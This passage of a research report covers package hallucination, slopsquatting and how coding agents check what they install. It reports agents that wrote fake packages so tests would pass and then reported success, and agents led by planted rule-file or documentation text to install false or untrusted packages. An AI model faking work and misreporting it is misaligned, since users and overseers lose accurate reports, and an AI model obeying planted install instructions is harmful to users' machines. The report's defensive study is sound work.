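Retrieval had by far the lowest average, even though it made the JavaScript results much worse. Seven of the eight models invented more npm names with it than without it. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm index or the way they searched it was the cause, so the problem may lie in their set-up rather than in retrieval itself. Anyone who adds retrieval still needs to test it separately for each language. Three other, more elaborate methods compare the scores of a stronger and a weaker model, or of different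 layers in one model. None of them lowered the average.

The smaller gains are less certain than they look. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the published rates under greedy decoding and default settings are identical in all four languages. This may be an error, since identical rates are very unlikely when only one of the settings involves randomness. Self-checking also had inconsistent effects. It more than halved Llama 3.1 8B's Python rate, from 24.5 to 10.8 percent, but doubled DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's, from 12.6 to 26.4 percent. Spracklen and colleagues had found a modest improvement for the same DeepSeek model.

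A method can also lower the rate by making the model name fewer packages. In Python, the eight models gave about 80,000 names under default settings, 39,000 with self-checking and 18,000 with nudging. Djire and colleagues therefore scored how well the suggested packages suited each task. Greedy decoding did best among the methods they scored. When the models wrote whole programs, nudging sometimes damaged the code, and 29 percent of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's Rust programs contained syntax errors.

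The ranking of the methods changed when the prompt told the model to install a package that did not exist. Greedy decoding then gave almost no protection, since the false name was already in the prompt. Retrieval or self-checking had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but even that rate was often high. With retrieval, Gemma 3 4B's rate fell from 77 to 11 percent in Python, but only from 90 to 83 percent in Ruby.

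### Fine-tuning and model editing

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. Spracklen and colleagues removed all the false names from the answers in their main experiment and fine-tuned two models on the 560,000 remaining examples. DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented package names fell to 2.7 percent, below that of any commercial model in their study, and CodeLlama's fell from 26.3 to 10.3 percent. Adding retrieval and self-checking lowered the rates only slightly further, to 2.4 and 9.3 percent.

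DeepSeek Coder's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, also fell by half, from 51.4 to 25.3 percent. Liu and colleagues, who retested the published models for the PackMonitor study, measured a similar loss for DeepSeek and a proportionally much larger one for CodeLlama, from 18.3 to 4.3 percent. The retrained models also often failed to follow instructions about answer format. Training on hundreds of thousands of package lists appears to have damaged skills that writing such lists does not require.

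Model editing tries to avoid this by changing a very small part of the model. In July 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, presented a method called BOUND. It starts with 50 prompts that regularly produce false names, together with the real and false names that the model gave for each. It then measures how strongly the model prefers the false names at the point where its answer begins:

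risk = (combined score of the false names) − λ × (combined score of the real names)

λ sets how much the real names count. BOUND calculates which five of the model's weight matrices (large tables of its parameters) affect this risk most. It leaves these matrices unchanged and trains small add-ons to them to make the real names more likely and the false names less likely, while keeping the model's other answers close to what they were.

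After editing, the share of package names that were false fell across three open models from 44.6 to 9.0 percent on the 50 prompts used for editing, and from 44.2 to 15.3 percent on other prompts of the same kind. Editing took under two minutes and produced a file of about 731 kilobytes. HumanEval scores changed by less than 1.5 points.

BOUND trains on requests for a list of packages, and its benefit shrank on other tasks. It reduced the share of invented names by 34 percent (from 33.4 to 22.0 percent) on prompts for `pip install` commands, but by only 13 percent (from 26.2 to 22.8 percent) on prompts for complete programs. The 13 percent reduction is the relevant one for developers who mostly ask a model for code.

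The same study shows why a low hallucination rate can be misleading. An older editing method, ROME, cut Llama 3.1's rate for install commands to zero, but the edited model no longer named any real packages either. When the researchers removed BOUND's goal of keeping real names likely, the share of answers with at least one real package also dropped, from 82 to 15 percent.

### Allowing only names on a list

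PackMonitor, from February 2026, is the only one of these methods claimed to remove false names entirely. It checks each token against a list of real packages before the model can write it and blocks any token that could not lead to a listed name, rather than trying to improve the model's knowledge.

The system monitors the model's output and stays inactive during explanations and ordinary code. It switches on after the model has written `pip install` inside a code block. Suppose the user wants to install Protocol Buffers and the list contains only `google-auth`, `google-cloud-storage`, `protobuf` and `requests`. The model might proceed as follows.

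| Name so far | Model's preferred next token | Does a listed name start this way? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `google` | Yes, two do | The model writes `google` |
| `google` | `-` | Yes, two do | The model writes `-` |
| `google-` | `protobuf` | No | PackMonitor blocks the token, and the model writes its next choice, `auth` |
| `google-auth` | a space or new line | The name is complete | The name ends |

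PackMonitor blocks a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. It allows a space or new line, which would end the name, only when the text so far is a complete name on the list. For instance, the model could not have stopped after `google-`.

PackMonitor's list had 706,618 names from PyPI. Searching it at every token would be slow, so the system first compiles it into a map of all the character sequences that spell a listed name. It builds the map once, in about four seconds, and then loads the stored copy in less than a tenth of a second. Across the five small open models in the study, answers took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer, an increase of 7 to 28 percent. The method needs control over the model's token scores, so someone who uses a commercial model through a website cannot add it.

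### What "zero hallucinations" means

In the main test, a second language model wrote prompts designed to draw out false names. Without protection, 3.3 to 8.4 percent of the five models' package names were false, and with PackMonitor none were. This result is correct but follows from the test's design. The researchers checked names against PyPI's list, which PackMonitor also enforces, so any name it allowed counted as real. Hillah and colleagues point out the same circularity in tests of detectors, where a program that flags every name missing from PyPI will score perfectly if the test defines a false name as one missing from PyPI.

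A name on the list can still be the wrong one. In the example above, the user ends up with `google-auth`, a real package that handles logging in to Google's services but cannot read Protocol Buffers. The model could have chosen the correct package at the first step, but not after it had written `google`. The study does not measure how often this happens. It reports unchanged HumanEval scores, but those problems ask for short, self-contained functions, so PackMonitor would rarely switch on. PackMonitor's developers acknowledge that a valid package may still not work in the user's program.

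The tests also covered only package names that follow `pip install` in a chat, and models seldom write that command unasked. The tests did not cover import statements, dependency files, or coding agents. The developers say the method could extend to npm and other package managers, but they have not tested this.

The guarantee also depends on how recent the list is. With an old list, the model cannot name packages published since, and it can still name ones that PyPI has removed. Updating the list solves both problems but also adds any packages attackers have registered in the meantime. For example, several models had repeatedly suggested `pip install huggingface-cli`, although the tool's real package has a different name. Bar Lanyado then registered that name with harmless contents and, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, counted 30,000 downloads in three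 months. PackMonitor would have blocked the name before he registered it but, with an up-to-date list, would have allowed it afterwards, even if the package had been malicious.

Spracklen and colleagues had raised this objection to registry lists in general a year and a half before PackMonitor appeared, because an attacker can get a package onto the list just by publishing it. They considered a list of known good packages more effective, though blunt and in constant need of updating. PackMonitor can enforce such a list as easily as a list of everything on PyPI. Protection against attackers then depends on whoever vets the packages, and the model can recommend only packages they have approved.

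### Checking the code after the model has written it

A detector can also examine finished code before anyone runs it. Detectors usually look up the imported names in the registry, so, like PackMonitor, they accept an invented name once someone has registered it. Hillah and colleagues, like Raj and Sahu, tried to catch these names by also examining the registry's information about each package.

Their detector gives each warning a probability. A name missing from PyPI gets 98 percent. A package first published within the past 180 days gets 40 percent if it has had only one release, 30 percent if the author field is empty, and 25 percent if its description is missing or only one word long. If several of these apply, the detector uses the highest figure. A company could block installation above one threshold and ask a person to review anything between that and a lower threshold.

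On 1,734 code samples, the additional checks raised ten warnings that a registry lookup had not. All ten were about two packages, `pyzenith` and `chartcraft`, registered in December 2025 and March 2026. Both had an empty author field, and the test prompts had specified both by name. Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either is malicious, and both may be legitimate new projects. The warnings show that the detector can flag recently registered names, but not that it can distinguish attacks from new projects.

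The 30 percent is the researchers' own estimate, not a measured rate. They started as if they had already seen three bad packages among ten, and designed the figure to change with experience. If the next 20 warnings of this kind were all false alarms, it would fall to 3 in 30, or 10 percent. An attacker can also avoid all three warnings within minutes by filling in an author's name, writing a proper description and publishing a second release.

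## Which attacks through registries have happened?

Attackers have done well-documented harm through package registries, mostly by adding malicious code to genuine packages they had taken over. There is much less evidence of harm from slopsquatting, in which attackers register package names that models invent. Researchers have shown that people and coding agents install packages under invented or unclaimed names, and some names that models suggest have carried malware. But no public case clearly shows a victim installing, on a model's advice, a package that an attacker had registered under a name the model invented.

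The word "slopsquatting", which combines "slop" (slang for low-quality AI output) and "typosquatting", dates from April 2025. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, suggested it to Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, and Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon. Bar Lanyado had already been warning of the attack for almost two years.

### The empty package called huggingface-cli

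Lanyado's best-known demonstration began with a survey. Willison (2024) reports in *1st April 2024* that Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented packages came up repeatedly. One was `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has a command-line tool of that name, but the tool comes in the `huggingface_hub` package.

Lanyado then published an empty package under this name, and Willison reports that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and says their cause is unclear.

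A registry counts every download of a file, whoever makes it. Mirrors copy new packages, security companies download them for inspection, and a company's build system may install the same package hundreds of times. To estimate how many downloads a package gets when nobody wants it, Lanyado also uploaded `blabladsa123`, which nobody had a reason to install. One researcher estimates that an unwanted package on npm gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day and then none. `huggingface-cli` got far more than that, with tens of thousands of downloads over three months, so people or their build systems were requesting it.

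We can't tell from the count how many people installed the package or where they got the name. Anyone who knew the tool could have guessed that the package had the same name, as the users in Tschacher's experiment guessed `scikit`. Others may have copied the command from a web page. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba had put the command in the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, one of its research projects. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that an attacker could have reached many machines through this name, but weak evidence of how many installations are caused by models.

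### A false name in copied instructions

The origin of the package name `react-codeshift` is clearer. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces it to a single change made on 17 October 2025 to a public collection of agent skills (text files containing instructions for a certain kind of task). The change added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. At least two included an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`. The npx command runs a JavaScript tool and, if the tool is not on the machine, first fetches a package of that name from npm.

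No such package existed. Eriksen thinks the model had merged two real ones, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, both of which rewrite old code automatically. The invented commands included file paths like those of the real tools.

By January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories (code projects) on GitHub, nearly all of them direct copies of the original collection. One user had put the file into more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. None of the projects was popular. Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, says nobody planted the name deliberately.

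Eriksen registered the name on 14 January with an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal background traffic, and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen found no victims, but attributes the twelve later downloads to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, since unwanted packages usually get no downloads after the first day. However, the package did not record which program had fetched it, and a download by a person trying out the skill would look the same in npm's statistics.

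How the name spread matters more than the downloads. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often a model repeats an invented name when given the same prompt again. But in this case a model had to invent the name only once, because every agent that loaded the skill then read the name from the file, whichever model the agent used.

### Unclaimed names in companies' documentation

People also write instructions that name packages nobody has registered. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of MikroORM, a database library, in July 2025. The instructions included the command `npx mikro-orm-esm`, which failed because npm had no package by that name. If a stranger had registered the name, npx would have prompted for permission to install the package, and Eriksen admits that the answer would have been yes.

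Many companies now also publish documentation for agents on their websites in a file called `llms.txt`, a plain-text guide to the site. Alon Hertz, a security researcher, searched these files for names that an outsider could claim. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, the search covered 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 files. On 120 sites, about 2 percent of those searched, a file pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered.

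Accounts of the study differ in some details. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, counts 227 install commands in the 120 files. 三村 (2026), in a fuller Japanese account, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, reports 8,565 files and more than 237 claimable names and addresses, including packages on six registries and abandoned addresses at web-hosting companies.

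Hertz published harmless packages under some of the names, and each package sent a signal when somebody installed it. The first signal came within four minutes, from a network that Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company's, and one from a second such company followed within the hour. A few dozen more signals arrived later. Security scanners also run new packages within minutes, so the speed alone proves little. But the packages also recorded which program had started the installation, and Heaton reports that these programs were the coding agents Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

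This is stronger evidence than a download count because it identifies the installer. Outsiders cannot confirm it with the companies, because Hertz withheld their names while they fixed their documentation. It also does not measure hallucination, since TechRadar lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, and copying mistakes alongside model-written documentation as possible reasons for the unclaimed names.

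Hertz also tested five configurations of leading models in two agent programs. 三村 reports that in some cases, when a task mentioned only the vendor, the agent looked up the vendor's documentation on its own and installed a package that the documentation named but the vendor had never registered.

During the study, Hertz found that a stranger had already exploited such a gap. Clerk, a company that sells login software, had documentation for agents that mentioned a command from one of its packages, but someone else had registered the command's name on npm as a separate package. An agent that ran the command through npx without first installing Clerk's package would have fetched the stranger's. Clerk has since changed its documentation to specify the package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`.

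The stranger's package appears to be `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes it as having no working code. Its install scripts sent the user's name, the computer's name, the current directory and the time to an anonymous web address. The address contained the word "depconf", which suggests the publisher was testing for dependency confusion. The package was hostile, but it isn't a proven case of slopsquatting, because the name came from Clerk's own command and the entry identifies neither a publisher nor any victims.

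### What makes an invented name worth registering

The value of a name to an attacker depends on how many people or agents will try to install it. For names that come straight from a model, a rough formula is:

expected installations = requests on the topic × share of answers containing the name × share of those answers that lead to an installation

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that users ask a model 50,000 questions a month on some topic, 2 percent of the answers contain the same hallucinated package name, and a tenth of those answers lead to an installation. An attacker who registers that name can expect 100 installations a month. Of these three inputs, an outsider can measure only the share of answers that contain the name, by querying the model. Names that recur reliably or that several models produce are the most useful to an attacker. Copies of the name in skill files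 or documentation lead to further installations, which this estimate leaves out.

A registry's log of failed lookups would show directly which nonexistent packages people try to install. Larson and Nesbitt were discussing these logs when Larson suggested the word "slopsquatting". PyPI or npm could use the logs to reserve the most requested names, or to look closely at anyone who registers one. An attacker with the same logs would have a ranked list of targets without querying a model. The logs would also contain the names of private packages that misconfigured package managers had looked up in the public registry, and an attacker needs those names for dependency confusion.

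Researchers who publish invented package names also run the risk that somebody will register them. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up three already public names that all the models in Churilov's study had produced. By 2 September 2026, somebody had registered `css-color-stop`, but `dns-sd` and `dom-ains` were still free.

### Why a package's existence proves little

The usual advice against slopsquatting is to check that a package exists before installing it. Schipper tested this on four names that Raj and Sahu give as examples of hallucinated packages, and PyPI had packages under all four.

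| Suggested name | What PyPI holds under that name | What the user probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| `pil` | A long-dormant project | `pillow`, for images |
| `faiss` | One release, from April 2019 | `faiss-cpu`, for similarity search |
| `tabula` | A formatter for text tables, last updated in 2012 | `tabula-py`, for extracting tables from PDF files |
| `haystack` | A tool for searching a program's memory, last updated in 2017 | `haystack-ai`, for building applications on language models |

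All four are the wrong packages, though Schipper does not suggest that any of them is malicious. They all pass a registry lookup, as an attacker's package would.

A package's absence from the registries is also weak evidence that an agent hallucinated its name. Schipper collected the install commands that coding agents had proposed on one laptop in August 2026. The 121 commands contained 34 different package names. Only one was missing from the registries, and it belonged to a program that Schipper had written but never published. Names such as `@ember/service` are also missing, although they are correct imports in Ember, a JavaScript framework that supplies them through another package.

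The sample covers one developer's work in one month, which is too small to estimate a rate. The agents proposed no invented names in it, which fits the low rates that Hillah and colleagues found for familiar libraries. Schipper's first script also mistakenly picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries", and all three were registered names.

### Malicious packages that come close

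The malware that Churilov found under at least one newly registered name is the closest to a proven case of slopsquatting. The sequence fits, because the model produced the name before the package existed. But the finding does not establish that the attacker chose the name because of a model, or that anyone installed the package because a model recommended it.

OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, says attackers used a name invented by AI models for "Events Channel", an npm package with 168,000 downloads. The download count is not enough to confirm this. Confirmation would require a record of models suggesting the name before the package appeared, and evidence of what the package does when installed.

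Other attackers target agents and their developers without needing a hallucinated name. ReversingLabs, a security company, has tracked malicious versions of the npm package `@validate-sdk/v2` since October 2025. The package looks like a tool for encoding data and checking hashes, but it steals any passwords and keys it finds in the program's environment. In February 2026 it became a dependency of `openpaw-graveyard`, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. The agent ran the malicious code, which gave the attackers access to the user's wallets. ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to a group called Famous Chollima and believes that its packages have fooled coding agents more often than people. Nothing indicates that a model had invented the package's name before the attackers used it.

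In June 2026 a single npm account published packages with names such as `openai-agents-helpers`, `ollama-helpers` and `anthropic-toolkit`, which look like add-ons for well-known AI products. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM*, their install scripts collected email addresses, cloud account names and details of the user's code projects, but avoided passwords and private keys. These packages and two from April had about 20,000 downloads in a month. OpenSourceMalware treats that figure as the minimum number of machines affected, but the true number could be lower because downloads also include scanners and repeated installations. A model might well invent names like these, but the report includes no test of whether any model does.

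OpenSourceMalware traced the account to the founder of a security start-up. It suspects the founder was collecting data for a product but could not prove it. Publishers of malicious packages are not always criminals. Many are "bug bounty" researchers, who look for security flaws in return for rewards, and in one case in 2026 the publisher was a model under test, Claude Mythos 5. OpenSourceMalware found that bug bounty researchers published 25 to 41 percent of the malicious packages added to the OSV database between October 2024 and January 2025. Total counts of malicious packages are therefore higher than the number of criminal attacks.

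These packages can still harm the people who install them. OSV's *MAL-2026-5385* (2026) describes a package called `@0xlr/clerk-auth`, which was presented as a "placeholder reservation" to warn a company about an unclaimed name. When installed, it sent out the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access tokens. GitHub advised treating any computer with the package as fully compromised.

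### When the name is right and the release is hostile

When an attacker takes over a genuine package, a user or agent can ask for the right name and still get malicious code, because the package manager delivers the newest version, which the attacker published. Looking up the name reveals nothing wrong, and the package has the long history and many users that detectors treat as signs of safety.

In September 2025 a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in new versions of genuine packages, including `@ctrl/tinycolor`, a colour library with about two million downloads a week. The install script in each infected version searched the machine for passwords and access tokens and posted them in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. If it found a token that allowed publishing on npm, it released infected versions of other packages the victim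 maintained. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known parts of the worm. A new version spread in November.

Version 12 of npm would have blocked the worm's install scripts by default, but the attackers could have made the same code run when the package was imported, which is how the first malicious litellm release worked.

In May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, without stealing a maintainer's password. They submitted a code change, which the project's automated system ran as a test. The test left doctored files in storage that the project's release process also used. When the release process next ran, it loaded these files, and the attackers' code took the temporary credential that allowed the process to publish on npm. Within minutes, the attackers had released malicious versions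 of dozens of TanStack packages.

OpenAI, one of the affected companies, reported that the malware had reached two employees' computers and taken some credentials from the internal code repositories those employees could use. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or altered its software, but it replaced the certificates that prove its applications are genuine.

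Slopsquatting has no documented harm on this scale, probably mainly because far fewer people install the packages involved. PyPI's estimates for litellm imply that an attacker who controlled its newest version would get at least 6 million installations a week, or about 36,000 an hour. `react-codeshift` had twelve downloads in the five days after its first download.

Slopsquatting is much easier, though, because it takes only an account and an unused name, while a takeover requires stolen credentials or a flaw in the project's release process. Many people also watch a popular package, so a malicious release may last only hours, whereas a little-used package can stay up for months. Slopsquatting is also hard to recognise afterwards. Attackers seldom explain how they chose a name, and a victim's records may show that an agent installed a package but not where it got the name. The lack of proven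 cases is therefore some evidence that the attack is rare, but not that it never happens.

### What the registries do

Registries try to block misleading names before anyone can publish under them. PyPI treats `google-auth`, `google_auth` and `Google.Auth` as the same name and rejects new names that look too much like existing ones. npm rejects a new unscoped name if it differs from an existing one only in punctuation. Both registries also block specific names, PyPI with a list of prohibited names and npm with placeholder packages.

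Churilov's study provides a rough test of these rules. Schipper reports that the early list of shared names that PyPI's security team reviewed had 109 Python names. Outsiders could register 41 of these, so the rules blocked the other 68, or 62 percent. The rules probably block a smaller share of invented names in general, because most are not close misspellings of real ones.

Once a package is public, registries, security companies and volunteers scan it for malware. Some scanners read the code, and others install the package in a sandbox and monitor what it does. Detection speed varies widely. The OpenSSF Package Analysis project flagged `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection` on 24 July 2026, OSV imported the warning on 27 July, and Amazon's scanner reported the package on 4 August. A security tool that relied on OSV alone would have missed it for the first three days. `@aspect-security/argon2`,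 one of the two April packages from the start-up founder's account, was still available about two months later, although its install script sent out the user's email address and computer name.

Publishers can also make a new package look old. The founder's `anthropic-toolkit` came with a script that published the same contents under twenty version numbers, from 0.1.0 to 1.2.1, in one afternoon. The package then looked like an established project to any tool that counts releases. Hillah and colleagues' detector flags young packages with a single release, so it would not have raised that warning. OpenSourceMalware recommends checking the date of the earliest release rather than the number of releases.

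PyPI's administrators can quarantine a package that somebody reports as suspicious, which prevents people from installing it while the administrators investigate. They can act before they are certain because they can lift the quarantine if the report was wrong. If the package is malicious, they remove it. npm also removes malicious packages, and it closed the founder's account after OpenSourceMalware's report. These measures don't protect a machine that has already run the code, so its owner still has to replace every password and token the code could have read.

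## Do coding agents check what they install?

Coding agents are fairly good at checking package names but poor at checking where packages come from. In tests from 2026, they rejected most misspelled names, but most agents installed from a stranger's registry when a project's setup instructions called for it. None refused to install a package version with a known security flaw. Text planted in files that agents treat as guidance also led them to false packages in many tasks, although some models recognised the manipulation and refused.

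### How an agent differs from a person copying a command

A person who gets an install command from a chatbot has to copy it into a terminal and run it. Few people research every package, but this step gives them a chance to notice an odd name or web address. An agent skips this step because it decides that a program needs a library, proposes a name and runs the installation itself. It then reads the result and tries something else if the command failed. Developers often let agents run commands without asking for approval.

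Unlike a chatbot without tools, an agent can search the registry or the web before it installs anything. If it tries to install an invented package that nobody has registered, the installation fails immediately and the agent can correct itself. A chatbot can correct the mistake only if the user reports it.

Both advantages shrink once an attacker has registered the name. In a Rust example from *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, project instructions specified `anywow` instead of the real package `anyhow`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 corrected the spelling only because the build failed, a warning they would not have had if `anywow` had existed.

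An agent can also invent a package name while trying to fix an error. *Slopsquatting* (Park, 2025), a report from the security company Trend Micro, describes a web application written by OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long answers. When the application crashed, the agent recommended installing `starlette-reverse-proxy` to fix it, but no package with that name existed on PyPI.

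Some agents hide failed installations. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) tested two agent systems that set up software projects, Repo2Run and SetupX. Each test project needed a package that the agent could not obtain, for example because it was on a private server and the agent had no password. In the first tests, the agents tried a normal installation. In almost every run, they then wrote a fake version of the package so that the project's tests would pass. Both systems usually reported success.

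A fake package written by the agent doesn't bring in a stranger's code, but it leaves the user unaware that the real package is missing. Telling the agent not to write one helped only partly. With that rule in SetupX's prompt, 15 of 24 runs still produced a fake, compared with all 16 runs without it. Matter got the best result, no fakes in 16 runs, from a simpler agent that had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem.

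None of these studies gave the same tests to people, so they can't show that agents are less careful than people overall. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* cites the closest comparison, a study by Singla and colleagues of 117,062 changes to projects' dependencies. In that study, agents chose versions with known security flaws in 2.46 percent of cases and people in 1.64 percent.

### An early test of web search

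In 2025, Park compared plain models with agents that could use tools. Park first gave eleven models 100 web-programming tasks, most of which called for the latest Python libraries. Park then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented package names and ran them by hand in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. Claude Code searched the web on its own. Cursor had add-ons for looking up current documentation and searching the web.

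Claude Code and Codex invented about half as many package names as the plain models, typically one or two on a hard task instead of two to four. Cursor invented the fewest but still made mistakes, such as listing `serverless-python-requirements`, an npm plugin, as a Python package.

The results suggest that live lookups help, but not by how much. Claude Code also had web search, so this was not a clean comparison of agents with and without web search. The products also used different models. Some tasks named libraries that do not exist. One asked for "the latest GraphitORM", and Cursor listed `graphitorm`. Choosing the ten worst tasks also exaggerates the improvement, because even the same models would probably have done somewhat better on a second attempt.

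### Lookalike names in setup instructions

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, from July 2026, is the most thorough test of what agents check. The researchers gave agents small Python projects and asked them, without any security advice, to read the files, install all the dependencies and confirm that the main module could be imported. Each project looked ordinary, but its files contained a trap, such as a misspelled package name or the address of an untrusted registry.

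The study covered seven models in four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and runs its commands. The seven include Cursor's automatic setting, which chooses a model for each request.

The name test used altered versions of 40 package names, with three runs for each. An agent passed if it used the correct name or gave a warning before running the install command. Nobody had registered the altered names, so no agent installed anything harmful in this part of the study. An agent that corrected the command only after running it still failed, because a real attacker's code might already have run.

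The table shows how many runs caught each trap. The three registry columns are explained below.

| Harness and model | Lookalike names (of 120) | Registry on the same machine (of 10) | Registry on the internet (of 10) | Registry hidden in a file (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 120 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 106 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
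| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 120 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 115 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 119 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 119 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 120 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cursor, automatic | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents caught the false name in 989 of 1,080 runs (92 percent). Cursor accounted for about half of the 91 failures. In 68 of the failures, the agent warned about the name only after running the command.

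How often agents caught an altered package name depended on how it was altered. They caught obvious misspellings, such as `nmupy` for `numpy`, in 268 of 270 runs. They caught every name with swapped letters in the project's own dependency file, probably because they had to read that file before installing. They did worst on names with changed punctuation, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`, and tried to install these in 53 of 270 runs. PyPI's rule against names that look too much like existing ones may prevent attackers from registering many of these. When the instructions gave an innocent-sounding reason for a misspelled name, agents tried to install it in 36 of 270 runs.

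Some agents missed misspelled package names even when a project had many of them. One project listed 377 misspelled packages in a single file. Opus 4.8 caught the problem in every run in both harnesses, while Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.3-codex and Cursor never did.

All nine combinations avoided one trap in every run. In this trap, the project's program stopped and displayed an error message with an instruction to install `data-utils`, a real but unrelated package. The agents noticed that the project's documents did not list this package and declined to install it. They were much less suspicious of an instruction in the documents.

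### Packages from an untrusted registry

In the registry tests, a package could have the correct name but come from a dangerous source. One project's README, the file that introduces a project and explains how to set it up, included an instruction to add a registry running on the same machine. This registry supplied `httpclient`, a harmless stand-in for password-stealing malware that collected the names of the machine's environment variables when a program imported it.

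Opus 4.8 in Claude Code refused to install the package in all ten runs. In those runs, it downloaded and unpacked the package and read the code. In a run that Sonnet 4.6 failed, it reported that the setup was complete without ever opening the package.

Trusting a registry on the same machine is sometimes reasonable, because developers do run local mirrors. The researchers left this trap out of a later experiment for that reason. The test with a registry at a temporary public web address is stronger evidence, and six of the nine combinations never caught that registry. Hiding the registry's address in a requirements file, which lists a project's dependencies, also fooled most agents. Some passed the file to pip without reading it line by line.

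Agents varied more on dependency confusion. In this test, an extra registry offered a fake version 99.0.0 of `pytest`, a common testing tool. The Claude Code and Copilot combinations avoided it in every run, but the Codex and Cursor combinations installed it in 35 of 40 runs.

In 270 runs, no agent declined to install a package version with a published security flaw. After installing it, Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaw in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot. A warning after installation is still useful for a security flaw, because the developer can upgrade before anyone exploits it, but malware may already have run by the time the warning appears.

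The models often missed threats during setup that they were able to recognize. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 installed the untrusted `httpclient` package in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, the model identified the problem all ten times.

Security instructions given in advance helped only with the risks they covered. The three Codex models' detection rate for the hidden registry rose from 0 to 93 percent as the instructions about checking sources became more specific, but the same instructions did not help with flawed versions. When instructed to check versions, Sonnet 4.6 refused one flawed package in all ten runs, up from two in ten.

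### The same model in different software

The researchers also changed only the harness, keeping the model and project the same. Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the same machine in all ten Claude Code runs but in only 9 of 30 Copilot CLI runs. Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot, catching the registry on the internet in all ten runs, compared with none of ten in Claude Code. On the two hardest kinds of lookalike name, it caught 55 of 60 in Copilot and 37 of 60 in Claude Code.

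A model's safety record in one product therefore does not carry over to another, and neither harness was safer against every trap. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* attributes the first result to Claude Code's pause before running commands and the second to Copilot's security-minded instructions. These explanations are less certain than the results, because the harnesses differ in their instructions, tools and order of work, and the experiment did not vary these separately. The runs were also non-interactive, so no person was reviewing commands during the pause.

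### A check before installation

The same researchers built a program of about 400 lines that works with Claude Code. It intercepts each `pip install` command before it runs and blocks the command if any of seven checks finds a problem:

- The name is very close to that of a popular package.
- PyPI has no package with that name.
- The package first appeared less than 30 days ago.
- The command uses a registry that is not on a short trusted list.
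- A requirements file contains a hidden registry address.
- The command makes pip use a different configuration file.
- The requested version has a known flaw that a later version fixes.

The program caught ten of the eleven traps it was tested on, including the flawed versions that every model had installed. It missed `data-utils`, the package suggested by the error message, because that package is real and nothing in the command looked wrong. The models had all refused to install `data-utils`, so using the program with any of them would have covered all eleven traps.

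The researchers designed the checks around these same traps, so the result shows that the idea works but not how it would perform against new attacks. The program inspects only pip commands, so it doesn't check the project dependencies an agent installs with `uv sync`, a command from another Python package manager. The published outline also accepts a registry if a trusted address appears anywhere in its web address. Comparing the whole host name would be safer.

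For slopsquatting, the check would block an invented name while it was unregistered and for the first 30 days after registration. An attacker could wait out those 30 days. A harmless-looking package from PyPI would then pass unless its name resembled a popular one, and most invented Python names differ from any real name by several characters.

False alarms seem rare for well-known packages. The name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, including `tomli`, which is one letter longer than `toml`. That test did not cover new or obscure packages, which the age check would flag more often.

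### Rule files that point to a false package

Many agents automatically load a rule file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, containing instructions for working on a project. Developers share these files online. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text hidden in a rule file could make an agent replace a real package with a false one, such as `numpy_hl` for `numpy`. This is induced hallucination because the false name comes from the rule file.

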